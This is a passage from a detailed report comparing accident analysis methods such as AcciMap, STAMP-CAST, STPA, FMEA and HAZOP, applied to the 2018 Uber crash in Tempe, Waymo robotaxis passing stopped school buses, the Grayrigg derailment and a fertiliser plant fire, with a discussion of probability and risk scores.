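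HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) turns the Swiss cheese model into categories on four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and the organisation. The researchers classed watching the television show as a "routine violation", the operator's competing tasks as a precondition, and the decision to give them all to one person as inadequate supervision. Fixed categories make it easier to compare many crashes, but the standard set stops at the organisation, so it leaves out regulators.

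FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) maps the functions a system performs and looks for ways ordinary variations in several of them could combine to cause an accident. At Tempe, seven of 13 functions varied in a way that mattered. EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) draws separate networks of tasks, information and the parties involved. Its "broken links" version, EAST-BL, is for predicting what could go wrong. Because the crash had already happened, the researchers marked broken nodes instead of broken links. They marked nine of 16 tasks, eight of 26 pieces of information and five of 19 parties as broken.

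The other two methods were AcciMap and CAST, which the researchers call STAMP-CAST. For the AcciMap, they listed 19 actors that might have influenced the crash, including the road and the Society of Automotive Engineers. They then drew 39 decisions, actions and events on eight levels, two more than usual, with arrows showing how one influenced another. The diagram goes back to a dispute in California, where regulators revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had no testing permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged Uber to test in his state.

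### The operator and the automation in three analyses

| | Fault tree | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Intervened too late because she was allegedly watching a show, had to monitor Uber's display and got no warning | Glanced at the road only intermittently while allegedly watching the show and monitoring the display | Got no warning, and Uber's training did not guard against phone use |
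| Behind the operator | Eight-hour shifts, repetitive work, being alone, complacency | Eight-hour shifts with one driver | Uber's training, and a lack of rules for safe testing |
| The automation | Automatic braking did not activate because engineers had disabled it | Classified the object at the third attempt and called for braking, which engineers had disabled | Misclassified the pedestrian and could not brake |
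| Behind the automation | Engineers' fear of false alarms | The decision to disable City Safety, and a lack of technical standards | Volvo let Uber disable City Safety, and Uber did not stop its engineers from doing so |

The fault tree includes the operator's shifts and solitary work as well as carelessness, and it is the only one of the three in which the researchers mention complacency. A thoughtful analyst can add such conditions to an event-based diagram, although the method doesn't require them. The researchers' description of the tree mentions neither misclassification nor anything above the level of the company.

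The AcciMap best explains why Uber was testing in Arizona, and under such loose rules. But it represents each decision as a box without showing what the decision-makers knew or believed. The researchers acknowledge this weakness.

STAMP-CAST should have done better here, because it treats the operator and the software as controllers with process models. But the CAST analysis does not discuss what Vasquez expected the car to do or how the software represented Herzberg's movement, and it concludes that the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback. The NTSB's later findings contradict this, since supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, the software did not use its tracking history, and the car suppressed braking without alerting the operator. A fuller analysis of those facts would probably have identified feedback as the main problem.

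All three methods also cover why Herzberg crossed where she did. The median had a brick path that looked like part of a crossing. Signs there directed people to use a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. On this point, the NTSB's statement of cause mentions only her behaviour, but the city evidently saw the path as a problem and later replaced the bricks with rocks.

### Why AcciMap came first

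The researchers judged the methods on four sets of criteria. One was how many levels each method covers, from equipment to government. Another was seven principles about accidents, including that accidents have many contributing factors and that performance drifts from safe to unsafe under pressure. The other two were soundness and practicality.

| Method | Levels covered, of six | Principles covered, of seven | Ease of use | Time needed |
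|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 6 | 6 | High | Low |
| STAMP-CAST | 6 | 5 | Low | High |
| EAST-BL | 5 | 5 | Medium | Medium |
| Fault tree | 4 | 5 | Medium | Medium |
| HFACS | 4 | 5 | High | Medium |
| STEP | 4 | 5 | High | Medium |
| FRAM | 4 | 3 | Low | High |
| Bow-tie | 3 | 4 | Medium | Medium |

Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered every level. Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap because it had the best ratings for practicality and tied with the fault tree for first place in soundness. It missed one principle, drift, which matters at Tempe. Their AcciMap shows one driver on an eight-hour shift, but not that Uber had previously used two people.

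The researchers rated the methods themselves. There were three raters, according to Stanton (2019), a policy guide also called *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. The researchers took both the levels and the seven principles from Rasmussen, who created AcciMap, and they admit that AcciMap's good score on the principles is perhaps unsurprising. However, they do not seem to have favoured their own work, since they rated EAST-BL, which Neville Stanton helped to create, poorly suited to road crashes.

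STAMP-CAST did less well in the comparison largely because it is slow and difficult to use. This is a serious drawback for a national body facing about 1,700 road deaths a year, even if it investigates only a few of them in depth. The drawback matters much less when investigators have a year or more to study one crash involving a new technology.

The researchers also had only the NTSB's short preliminary report and news stories to work from, and some of their facts turned out to be wrong. They describe the road as unlit, although the NTSB found that the street lighting was bright enough for Herzberg to be seen. They also say Vasquez looked up half a second before impact, but it was about a second.

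They also appear to have treated the two braking systems as one. They say the software called for emergency braking but none occurred because Uber had disabled Volvo's system to avoid an erratic ride. According to the NTSB, Uber suppressed its own system's braking because of false alarms and disabled Volvo's because of the clash over radar and brake commands, two problems that need different remedies.

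Stanton thought new details were unlikely to change the comparison. This is reasonable for the number of levels each method covers, which hardly depends on the crash. It is less convincing for how well the methods explain automation, because the researchers knew little about how the software worked. All eight analyses also used evidence that other people had collected, so the study cannot show whether one method would have led investigators to ask for the tracking data sooner. The researchers also call for tests of whether different analysts would produce the same AcciMap.

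### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person can similarly absorb the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". It can happen by accident or by design, and she thinks news coverage contributes to it.

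She opens with Tempe, writing when Vasquez might be charged but had not been. Her other examples include Air France 447 and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which headlines blamed human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but their control room did not directly show the cooling water level, and they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them.

The aftermath looks much like what she predicted. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Arizona did suspend Uber's permission to test, and the company closed its Tempe operation. But no court had to decide whether Uber's omissions amounted to a crime, a question the French courts did have to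 decide for Airbus and Air France.

The case fits Elish's definition less well than her prediction, because the definition requires that the person had limited control and that the blame was misplaced. Vasquez could have braked or steered at any moment. The street lighting was adequate, and no instrument misled her, whereas the pilots of flight 447 were trying to do their job with confusing instruments. Uber had assigned her to watch the road, and she knew about the phone ban. She put the phone in place about 15 minutes before setting off, so she did not simply drift into distraction as the software drove. She ignored her main task for a third of the trip and deserves some of the blame.

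Green thinks the safety driver should not have been charged. He argues that nobody can watch the same monotonous road with full attention for 73 laps, so her lapse was a predictable result of the job. He also doubts that every normal driver would have avoided Herzberg. He is right that lapses were inevitable, but that is a weaker defence for streaming a television show than for letting her mind wander.

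Green would judge causes by who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the crash. By this test, he finds that Uber and Herzberg, who could have waited for the car to pass, both had a far better opportunity than Vasquez. He calls Herzberg's behaviour probably the major cause, but his test implicates Uber more. Uber had months to act and knew that 18 operators had used their phones. It trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but ran software that did not account for them. It could have kept the second person in the car, checked the recordings or solved the radar problem before the crash instead of after it.

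Vasquez therefore deserved blame, but she bore all of the criminal liability for a failure that Uber had more ways to prevent. The charge against her required prosecutors to judge one person's conduct over one evening. Uber contributed through many decisions that different people made over months, and most of those decisions would have been harmless if the operator had always paid attention.

When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. It limited speed to 25 mph and time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its rules, and other companies could test cars there as Uber had.

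## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, so its cars have no equivalent of the operator in Tempe. In autumn 2025, some of them began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Nobody is known to have been hurt. An investigator therefore has no crash to work back from, only a series of similar violations that continued after a software fix meant to end them.

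When children get on or off an American school bus, the driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other traffic has to wait until the signals are off, including oncoming traffic on an undivided road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near the children, and drove down the other side past the stop arm.

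The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of the Atlanta event from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only this one incident on file, but it thought others had very probably occurred because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the fault in the recall report it filed with NHTSA that December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are programmed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In a software release dated 20 August, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing.

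The software had included the instruction to keep out of the way before August and, according to Waymo, the instruction had not caused this behaviour. It became dangerous in combination with the new predictions. In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action was ending the stop too soon. The fix gave waiting for a bus with active signals priority over getting out of its way.

### A fix, a recall and more violations

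| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First violation that Waymo later linked to the fault |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school-run times |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
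| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin after an error by a remote assistant |
| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes an Austin school bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars |

Most of the known violations happened in Austin, Texas. The school district had documented 19 by late November, and Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the district put the average at 1.5 a week. The district's lawyer complained that five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo did not finish installing the updates until 17 November, so those five violations don't show that the fix failed.

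The district wanted Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but said its fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

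School Transportation News reported that the district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes the violation of 25 March, when children were boarding the bus.

NHTSA opened the recall query because most of the incidents it had counted came after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). It also promised to answer NHTSA's questions and said it would welcome more discussion of how recalls should work for software that a company can keep updating (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

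Neither side's statement shows how well the fix worked. The faulty release had been on most of the fleet for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it, while NHTSA's later period could run for almost a year. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the weekly rate had dropped substantially. Austin's figures suggest that it did drop, since the count rose by five in the eight weeks after 20 November, although schools were closed for some of that time. But if NHTSA's count includes Austin's first 19 incidents, nearly all of which must have come before the update was complete, there must have been close to 20 or more later incidents for those to be the majority.

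Waymo's statement is about citations, and a car can pass a stopped school bus without getting one. Waymo found the first violation in September through its own monitoring, and that violation never led to a citation. Schools are closed for much of the summer, so "since March" covers fewer school days than it might seem.

### A question sent to Michigan

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the Austin violation of 12 January. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

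The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, more than a thousand miles away, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no collision.

In remote assistance, a person at another location gives a driverless car information or advice. That same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

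By that definition, the agent in the Austin case was closer to a sensor than a driver. The agent's answer changed one value in the car's process model, and the decision to go came from the software. The law firm Reyes Law argues that remote assistance is a decision-maker that can override the car's cautious defaults. That describes the effect better, because the car had stopped correctly and one wrong answer from the agent was enough to set it moving again.

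The recall would probably not have prevented the January incident on East Oltorf Street. The new software keeps a car waiting for a bus with active signals, but the car first has to determine that the signals are active. On East Oltorf Street, the car sent a query about whether they were, and by the NTSB's account it drove on after receiving a wrong answer. According to Waymo, the September fault instead made cars drive on when they were already yielding to a bus.

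The NTSB's account is preliminary and has not yet given a probable cause, but the trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its report *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline attributes the illegal pass to the nearest person in the chain of causes, a remote agent in another state. An investigator who traced the causes further back would ask what pictures the agent had, how long the agent had to answer, and why the car could act on that answer without a second opinion.

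NHTSA had asked some of this before the event. The first item of its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asks about the role of remote assistance and how the car or an assistant decides that the car may pass a stopped bus. NHTSA also requested video of any remote assistance in each incident. Waymo's answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the agent's mistake.

### One link among several

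The September fault suits an event-based model well. The new release changed the predictions, the software determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove past. Waymo's engineers found the mechanism in October and changed the software, and every car had the update within eight weeks of the first known violation. Pilots waited much longer for the corrected TCAS logic after Überlingen, but Waymo owned every car and could update them all remotely.

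The violation of 12 January then needs a separate chain of events, in which the agent's answer is the faulty link. Retraining the agents might remove that link, but the next violation could have another cause. An analyst who deals with each chain as it appears may explain every violation correctly and still leave the children at risk.

A fault tree drawn at the start could have avoided this. Its top event would be "car passes a stopped school bus", with an OR gate below it joining four possible failures: the car might not recognise the bus, might recognise it and fail to stop, might stop and then decide it was in the way, or might stop and receive a wrong answer. Waymo's update dealt with the third. The weakness here is starting from a known defect instead of the unwanted event, and event-based methods don't require analysts to do that.

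Recall forms encourage manufacturers to explain incidents by a defect, because they require a description of the defect and its remedy. NHTSA's information request instead covered any case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason. Waymo could therefore have repaired the defect in every car, as it reported, and most of the incidents NHTSA counted could still have happened after the repair.

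### Who could see that the fix was not enough

The following control structure is an original analysis based on the official documents and news reports, not a published application of STAMP.

| Controller | What it could do | Feedback | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car | Stop, wait or drive on | Its sensors and the remote assistant's answers | Could end a correct stop because of a bad prediction or a wrong answer |
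| The remote assistant | Answer the car's questions | Not made public | Gave a wrong answer that nobody corrected in time |
| Waymo | Change the software, or restrict when and where cars drive | Its own monitoring, citations and letters from the district | Kept driving at school-run times after the update proved insufficient |
| The school district | Record violations, issue citations and complain | Cameras on its buses | Could not make Waymo stop |
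| NHTSA | Demand information and press for a recall | Media reports, the district's letter and Waymo's answers | Opened a query about the fix almost a year after Waymo had finished it |

The district's cameras gave the clearest early warning. The 12 January violation came exactly eight weeks after Waymo updated the last car, and the district announced it two days later. NHTSA opened its query nearly ten months after that. The agency may have been studying Waymo's answers in the meantime, but the public record contains no explanation for the delay. Waymo could have known first, since its monitoring had detected the September violation, but it has not said when it learned of the later ones.

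The school district had the evidence but could only ask Waymo to act, because a 2017 Texas law bars local bodies from regulating automated cars. Similarly, the computer at Fort Totten that recorded where trains had been could not stop them.

Waymo had the authority to restrict when and where its cars drove, but in Austin it refused to keep them off the road when children were travelling to and from school. After problems at freeway construction zones in 2026, its safety committee did restrict freeway driving until engineers could find and deal with the causes, according to a recall report (NHTSA, 2026).

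The refusal was defensible in November, because Waymo had just finished an update aimed at a fault it understood, and the district was asking for more than eight hours a day. It became harder to defend after 12 January, when an updated car passed a bus. Waymo could also have chosen something less drastic, such as requiring two agents to agree before a car may pass anything that might be a school bus. More cars would then hold up traffic behind buses with faulty signals. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour, so it may have done something like this, but it hasn't published the details.

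Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the same bus. The comparison is relevant to whether robotaxis make the streets safer overall. But it's reasonable to expect more of Waymo, because a fault in shared software can recur in any of its cars and Waymo can correct them all at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

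### What a recall can control

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer tells owners to take their cars to a dealer. Waymo had no owners to notify or dealers to involve, and it filed its recall 23 days after updating the last car, so the recall itself did not change how the cars drove.

Recall feedback was also poorly suited to software. Manufacturers generally have to send NHTSA eight quarterly reports on a recall and then three annual ones, as Ansley, the head of NHTSA's recall management division, reminded Waymo in a letter about a different recall. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have been repaired. That is useful for a faulty brake hose, because replacing the hose fixes the problem. Waymo's figure was 100% from the first day, but NHTSA could not tell from it whether the cars still passed stopped school buses.

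The recall was still useful because it recorded exactly what Waymo thought was wrong and when it thought it had finished fixing it, so NHTSA could compare that date with the dates of later incidents. Waymo has a point that recall procedures fit updatable software badly. A better procedure might require the company to report how many stopped school buses its cars encountered after an update and how many they passed.

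### Who answers for an empty car

Texas traffic law requires a driver to stop for a school bus with its signals on. When no one is driving, the state's 2017 law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, whether or not that owner is in the car, so the Austin district sent its $300 citations to Waymo. Fines for all 24 violations reported by mid-January would have totalled $7,200, too little to deter a company of Waymo's size. The citations were more useful as feedback. Waymo matched 12 of them, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, to the September fault.

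Recall law applies to the manufacturer. NHTSA can investigate, demand documents and press for a new or wider recall if it finds the first one inadequate. If Waymo failed to answer the information request properly, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 a day, and about $139 million for a series of violations, but these penalties don't apply to passing a stopped school bus.

Both laws apply to Waymo, because it develops the system, owns the cars and runs the service. At Cali, the pilots, the airline and the database supplier could each blame the others, but Waymo has less room to do so. Neither law requires finding the remote assistant at fault, which makes it harder to turn the assistant into a moral crumple zone. The assistant's answer and the design that let a single answer release the car were apparently both necessary for the violation of 12 January, so each has a degree of responsibility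 of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, although Waymo chose the design and the assistant only worked within it.

But if somebody were injured, a court would have to decide whether Waymo had been negligent, and a fine for a traffic violation would not settle that. A prosecutor might also look for an individual to charge, as prosecutors did in Tempe.

### What is still open

NHTSA's query does not establish that the fix failed. The regulator has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so the public cannot work out how many came after the update. In December 2025, NHTSA also asked how often each Waymo car encounters a stopped school bus, but no figure has been published. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a drop in incidents reflects safer cars or just fewer encounters.

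It is also unknown how many of the later incidents involved remote assistants. If most did, the November fix may have worked, and the main problem now is how cars request remote help. If the cars mostly drove on without remote help, the fix was incomplete or the software has another fault. A Senate investigation has raised concerns about companies' use of remote assistants more generally, according to School Bus Fleet.

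The NTSB is investigating the Austin events as a group and intends to issue safety recommendations. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Waymo's fleet may be much larger by then. In October 2026 Claims Journal carried reports that the company planned to expand it fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If the new cars meet school buses as often as the present ones do, Waymo will have to cut its rate of violations by four-fifths to keep the total from rising.

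## Studies that compare the methods

An analyst who applies STPA to the 737 MAX today already knows about the misaligned sensor, so finding it again proves little about the method. Comparative studies apply several methods to the same system or accident, so analysts at least have the same hindsight whichever method they use. Systemic methods usually take longer to learn than event-based ones. To justify that time, they should find more hazards, and the extra ones should include some that would otherwise hurt people. Different analysts using the same systemic method should also find much the same hazards. Most of the evidence is about the number of hazards found, which is the easiest of these results to measure.

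### Three analyses of the Grayrigg derailment

On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed on a set of points near Grayrigg in Cumbria, England. One passenger died and 30 people suffered serious injuries. Points have two movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another, and metal bars keep those rails the right distance apart. At Grayrigg the bars had failed one after another. A track manager had volunteered to inspect the points five days earlier but forgot, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

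Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment with STAMP, AcciMap and a version of the Swiss cheese model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has used in its investigations since 2002. Underwood did the STAMP and Swiss cheese analyses and Waterson did the AcciMap, both working from the official accident report. They then checked each other's work and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

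All three methods covered the whole hierarchy up to the regulator, although Underwood and Waterson had to add a level to the ATSB chart, as ATSB investigators had done before them. STAMP gave the fullest account of who was supposed to control what, and only STAMP showed how missing feedback affected managers. This matters for an accident in which an inspection was recorded but never took place. STAMP took about twice as long as either of the other methods, and its results filled several documents, while the others each fitted on one chart. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the ATSB model suits working investigators, who are under pressure to finish, and that STAMP may suit researchers better.

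This result gives some support to Hopkins and to Larouzee and Le Coze, who argue that the Swiss cheese model can lead investigators to organisational factors. But the ATSB had modified the model heavily and borrowed its chart format from AcciMap, so the result may not hold for the unmodified model.

All three methods were limited to the facts that the investigators had recorded. The official report contained nothing about national government, so the top level of the AcciMap stayed empty. It also contained too little about Network Rail, the company that managed the track, for the STAMP analysis to show whether years of reorganisation had made an accident more likely.

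The study is weaker evidence on reliability, meaning whether different analysts would get the same results. Underwood and Waterson rated STAMP and the ATSB model as moderately reliable and AcciMap as less so, mainly because AcciMap comes with fewer instructions. These ratings were their own judgement, like those in the eight-method study of the Tempe crash. They did not have the resources for a real test, which would need several people to analyse the same accident separately. They did notice that analysts using STAMP might well differ over unsafe decisions, because they sometimes found it hard to distinguish the reason for a decision from its context.

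### Twenty-one students and three methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: the controller for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and TCAS. One group applied each method to each system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software, such as a rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving.

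| Method | Share of all the requirements | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

With STPA, the students produced about a third more requirements than with FMEA and nearly twice as many as with fault trees. STPA also took longer, but by a smaller proportion, so they wrote slightly more requirements per minute with it than with FMEA. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

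Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of the correct answers that somebody found. They had no list of correct answers, and instead divided the number of requirements from each method by the sum for all three. A method could therefore score higher by producing more requirements, whatever their quality. A trivial requirement for a TCAS display also counts as much as a rule for what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller disagree, which the crew over Überlingen needed.

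The second measure may favour STPA, because the list of types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. The two-hour limit may have disadvantaged STPA, since its groups used nearly all of their time and might have found more if they'd had longer. Each method's scores come from only three group reports. The students had little experience of safety analysis, so the experiment is better evidence of how quickly beginners can use these methods than of what experts find with them.

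### Similar results for a braking system

By contrast, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that the two methods deliver similar results. They used FMEA to analyse a car's forward collision avoidance system, which detects obstacles with radar and a camera, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They then compared the results with those of an STPA that Sulaman had led three years earlier.

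The hazards that STPA and FMEA found in Sulaman's comparison did not overlap completely. STPA found more that came from software errors, while FMEA found more that came from component failures, according to *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That paper also cites a number of studies in which STPA found everything the older methods found and more. Sulaman's result differs from these, which is a reason to use both methods when there is enough money.

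FMEA may have done better here than in Stuttgart because Sulaman and colleagues used a version adapted to software. They gave each component a function and asked how that function could go wrong, and they counted software defects and errors in the connections between components as causes. For example, they could list "brakes when it should not" as a failure mode even if no part was faulty. But an analyst using FMEA still considers one cause at a time and could easily miss a hazard that arises only when two working parts interact.

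The study has two limitations. The research group already had its STPA results when it carried out the FMEA, so the analyses were not independent. It also had no accident or set of known faults to check the results against, so the methods would still have looked similar if both had missed the same serious hazard.

Leveson and colleagues had earlier analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes with both STPA and the aviation industry's standard process for assessing new designs, which includes functional hazard assessment, fault trees and FMEA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that STPA identified hazards that the standard process missed, especially ones involving software, people and operations. The result fits what happened with MCAS, but Leveson developed STPA, so the comparison was not independent.

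### The fertiliser plant that caught fire

The best-controlled comparison comes from outside transport and involves HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the usual method in the chemical industry. A team of about half a dozen specialists works through a design section by section and asks how the process could deviate from what the designers intended. The team might consider "no flow" in a pipe, for example, then look for causes and consequences. HAZOP covers more than failures, because a pipe can have no flow when nothing has broken.

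Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons of HAZOP and STPA exist, and that the published ones are often flawed. She says they usually compare a HAZOP team of experts with an STPA team of beginners, and often use very simple systems. She considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the best of them. It examined a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal system, which has both automatic and human controls.

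A HAZOP team had analysed this system before the plant opened. The team followed industry standards, its leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions but missed the requirement that the valve supplying seal gas close when the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down automatically. This omission was one of the factors that contributed to a later hydrogen fire at the plant.

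An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. It could ask questions, but the researchers limited the answers to information from before the plant opened. The STPA team identified the causes of the incident and the corrective actions the plant adopted afterwards. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

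According to Leveson, the hazards that HAZOP missed mostly involved automation and the people working with it. In one kind, an automatic shutdown works in all but one case, and the exception confuses an operator who has come to rely on it. In another, the automation shuts down part of the plant just as an operator commands a valve to open. The two actions overlap in the same way as the two orders to the Tupolev's crew. A HAZOP team starts from the flow in a pipe, so it has no particular reason to ask who else is sending commands to the valve.

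This is the only one of these studies that checked the results against a real accident, and the result is impressive because the STPA team didn't know about the fire. But the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed a hazard, so the comparison could not have favoured HAZOP. The study shows that STPA can find a hazard that a good HAZOP misses, but not how often this happens or how often the reverse does. To find that out, researchers would also need accidents at plants where STPA was used first and missed something. Leveson also doesn't give the number of recommendations the STPA team made, to compare with the 436, so it's unclear how much unnecessary work each method would have caused.

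### What an STPA costs

The studies disagree on whether systemic methods take longer. STAMP took twice as long as the other methods in the Grayrigg study, and STPA took the students in Stuttgart between a quarter and a third longer than the other methods. At the fertiliser plant, STPA took less than half as long as HAZOP. Leveson says that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard methods, particularly once analysts have training and experience. Inexperience could explain the students' extra time but not the Grayrigg result, because both researchers there already knew the methods. The results also depend on which method is used for comparison. A HAZOP requires a group of specialists for a long time, whereas one person can draw a Swiss cheese chart from a published report.

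STPA can produce too many results to follow up in full. Elizebeth and colleagues used it to study electric air taxis that take off and land vertically, on a route between London Heliport and the aerodrome at Silverstone. They identified 317 unsafe control actions by pilots, operators, air traffic services and others, so they selected 110 as high priority and worked out how each could happen. These 110 led to 377 causal factors and 432 requirements, some of which were duplicates. A second round of ranking reduced the list to 124 requirements, and existing aviation rules did not cover 56 of them.

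The 56 gaps are a useful result for a service with no accident record to learn from, but nearly two-thirds of the unsafe control actions never reached the last step of the analysis. The HAZOP also produced a long list, with 436 actions. An engineer with hundreds of findings and a limited budget has to decide what to fix first, traditionally by estimating how likely each one is.

### The dispute over probabilities

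Leveson thinks the probability of an accident caused by software or a design error cannot be known. Engineers can measure how often mechanical parts wear out, but software doesn't wear out. Leveson traces most of the losses software causes to bad requirements, like the instruction given to the English reactor's programmers. An instruction has no failure rate, and anyone who noticed the mistake in it would correct it rather than estimate its probability.

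Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) share this distrust in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what developers of artificial intelligence can learn from past disasters. They describe how organisations multiply the failure probabilities of individual components, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk. These probabilities may come from the component's manufacturer, and they usually assume proper maintenance, which the defences at Bhopal did not get.

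Regulators and reliability engineers defend estimating likelihood on practical grounds. An aviation authority cannot demand that every hazard be impossible, so it sets limits, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer that can afford only one of two changes has to compare them, and severity alone doesn't help much because many errors in aviation could, in the worst case, kill everyone on board. An engineer who refuses to estimate likelihood will still choose between the changes, but nobody else will be able to check the reasons for the choice.

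Both sides are partly right, because a loss from a design error depends on two things:

rate of losses = rate of the triggering situation × probability that the design turns it into a loss

Engineers can often measure how frequently software meets a given situation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000 and a fleet makes a million flights a year. The fleet's software will then meet that situation about ten times a year. For a known flaw, engineers can also simulate the situation to test how the software responds. With real figures, a manufacturer could rank the flaws it has already found.

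Neither factor is known for a flaw that nobody has thought of. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against a claim that a whole system meets a numerical target, because such a claim implies that the analyst has listed everything that could go wrong. Boeing could have counted false sensor readings on the 737 MAX, but no statistic would have revealed its mistaken assumptions about pilots.

### Scores in place of probabilities

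Many engineers use scores instead of exact probabilities. In FMEA, an analyst rates a failure for severity, probability and detectability and multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number. Sulaman and colleagues used scales from 1 to 5, so their risk priority numbers could range from 1 to 125.

Multiplying scores can produce odd results. On their probability scale, 1 stands for 0.01% and 5 for 50%. A failure that is 5,000 times as likely therefore gets a score only five times as high. Suppose two failures both score 3 for detectability. One could cause a crash but is very unlikely, and the other is very likely but has no impact:

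5 × 1 × 3 = 15

1 × 5 × 3 = 15

The two get the same priority, though most engineers would ignore the second. The detectability scale, as printed, gives 5 to a cause that existing checks will very probably detect and 1 to one they will very probably miss. An analyst who followed it literally would give higher priority to the faults that are easiest to catch.

STPA has no risk scores of its own, so researchers have begun to add them. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the air-taxi ranking. It counts 318 unsafe control actions, one more than the companion paper, but both papers select 110. The ranking combines how bad the loss could be, where the controller sits in the control structure, and what experts think.

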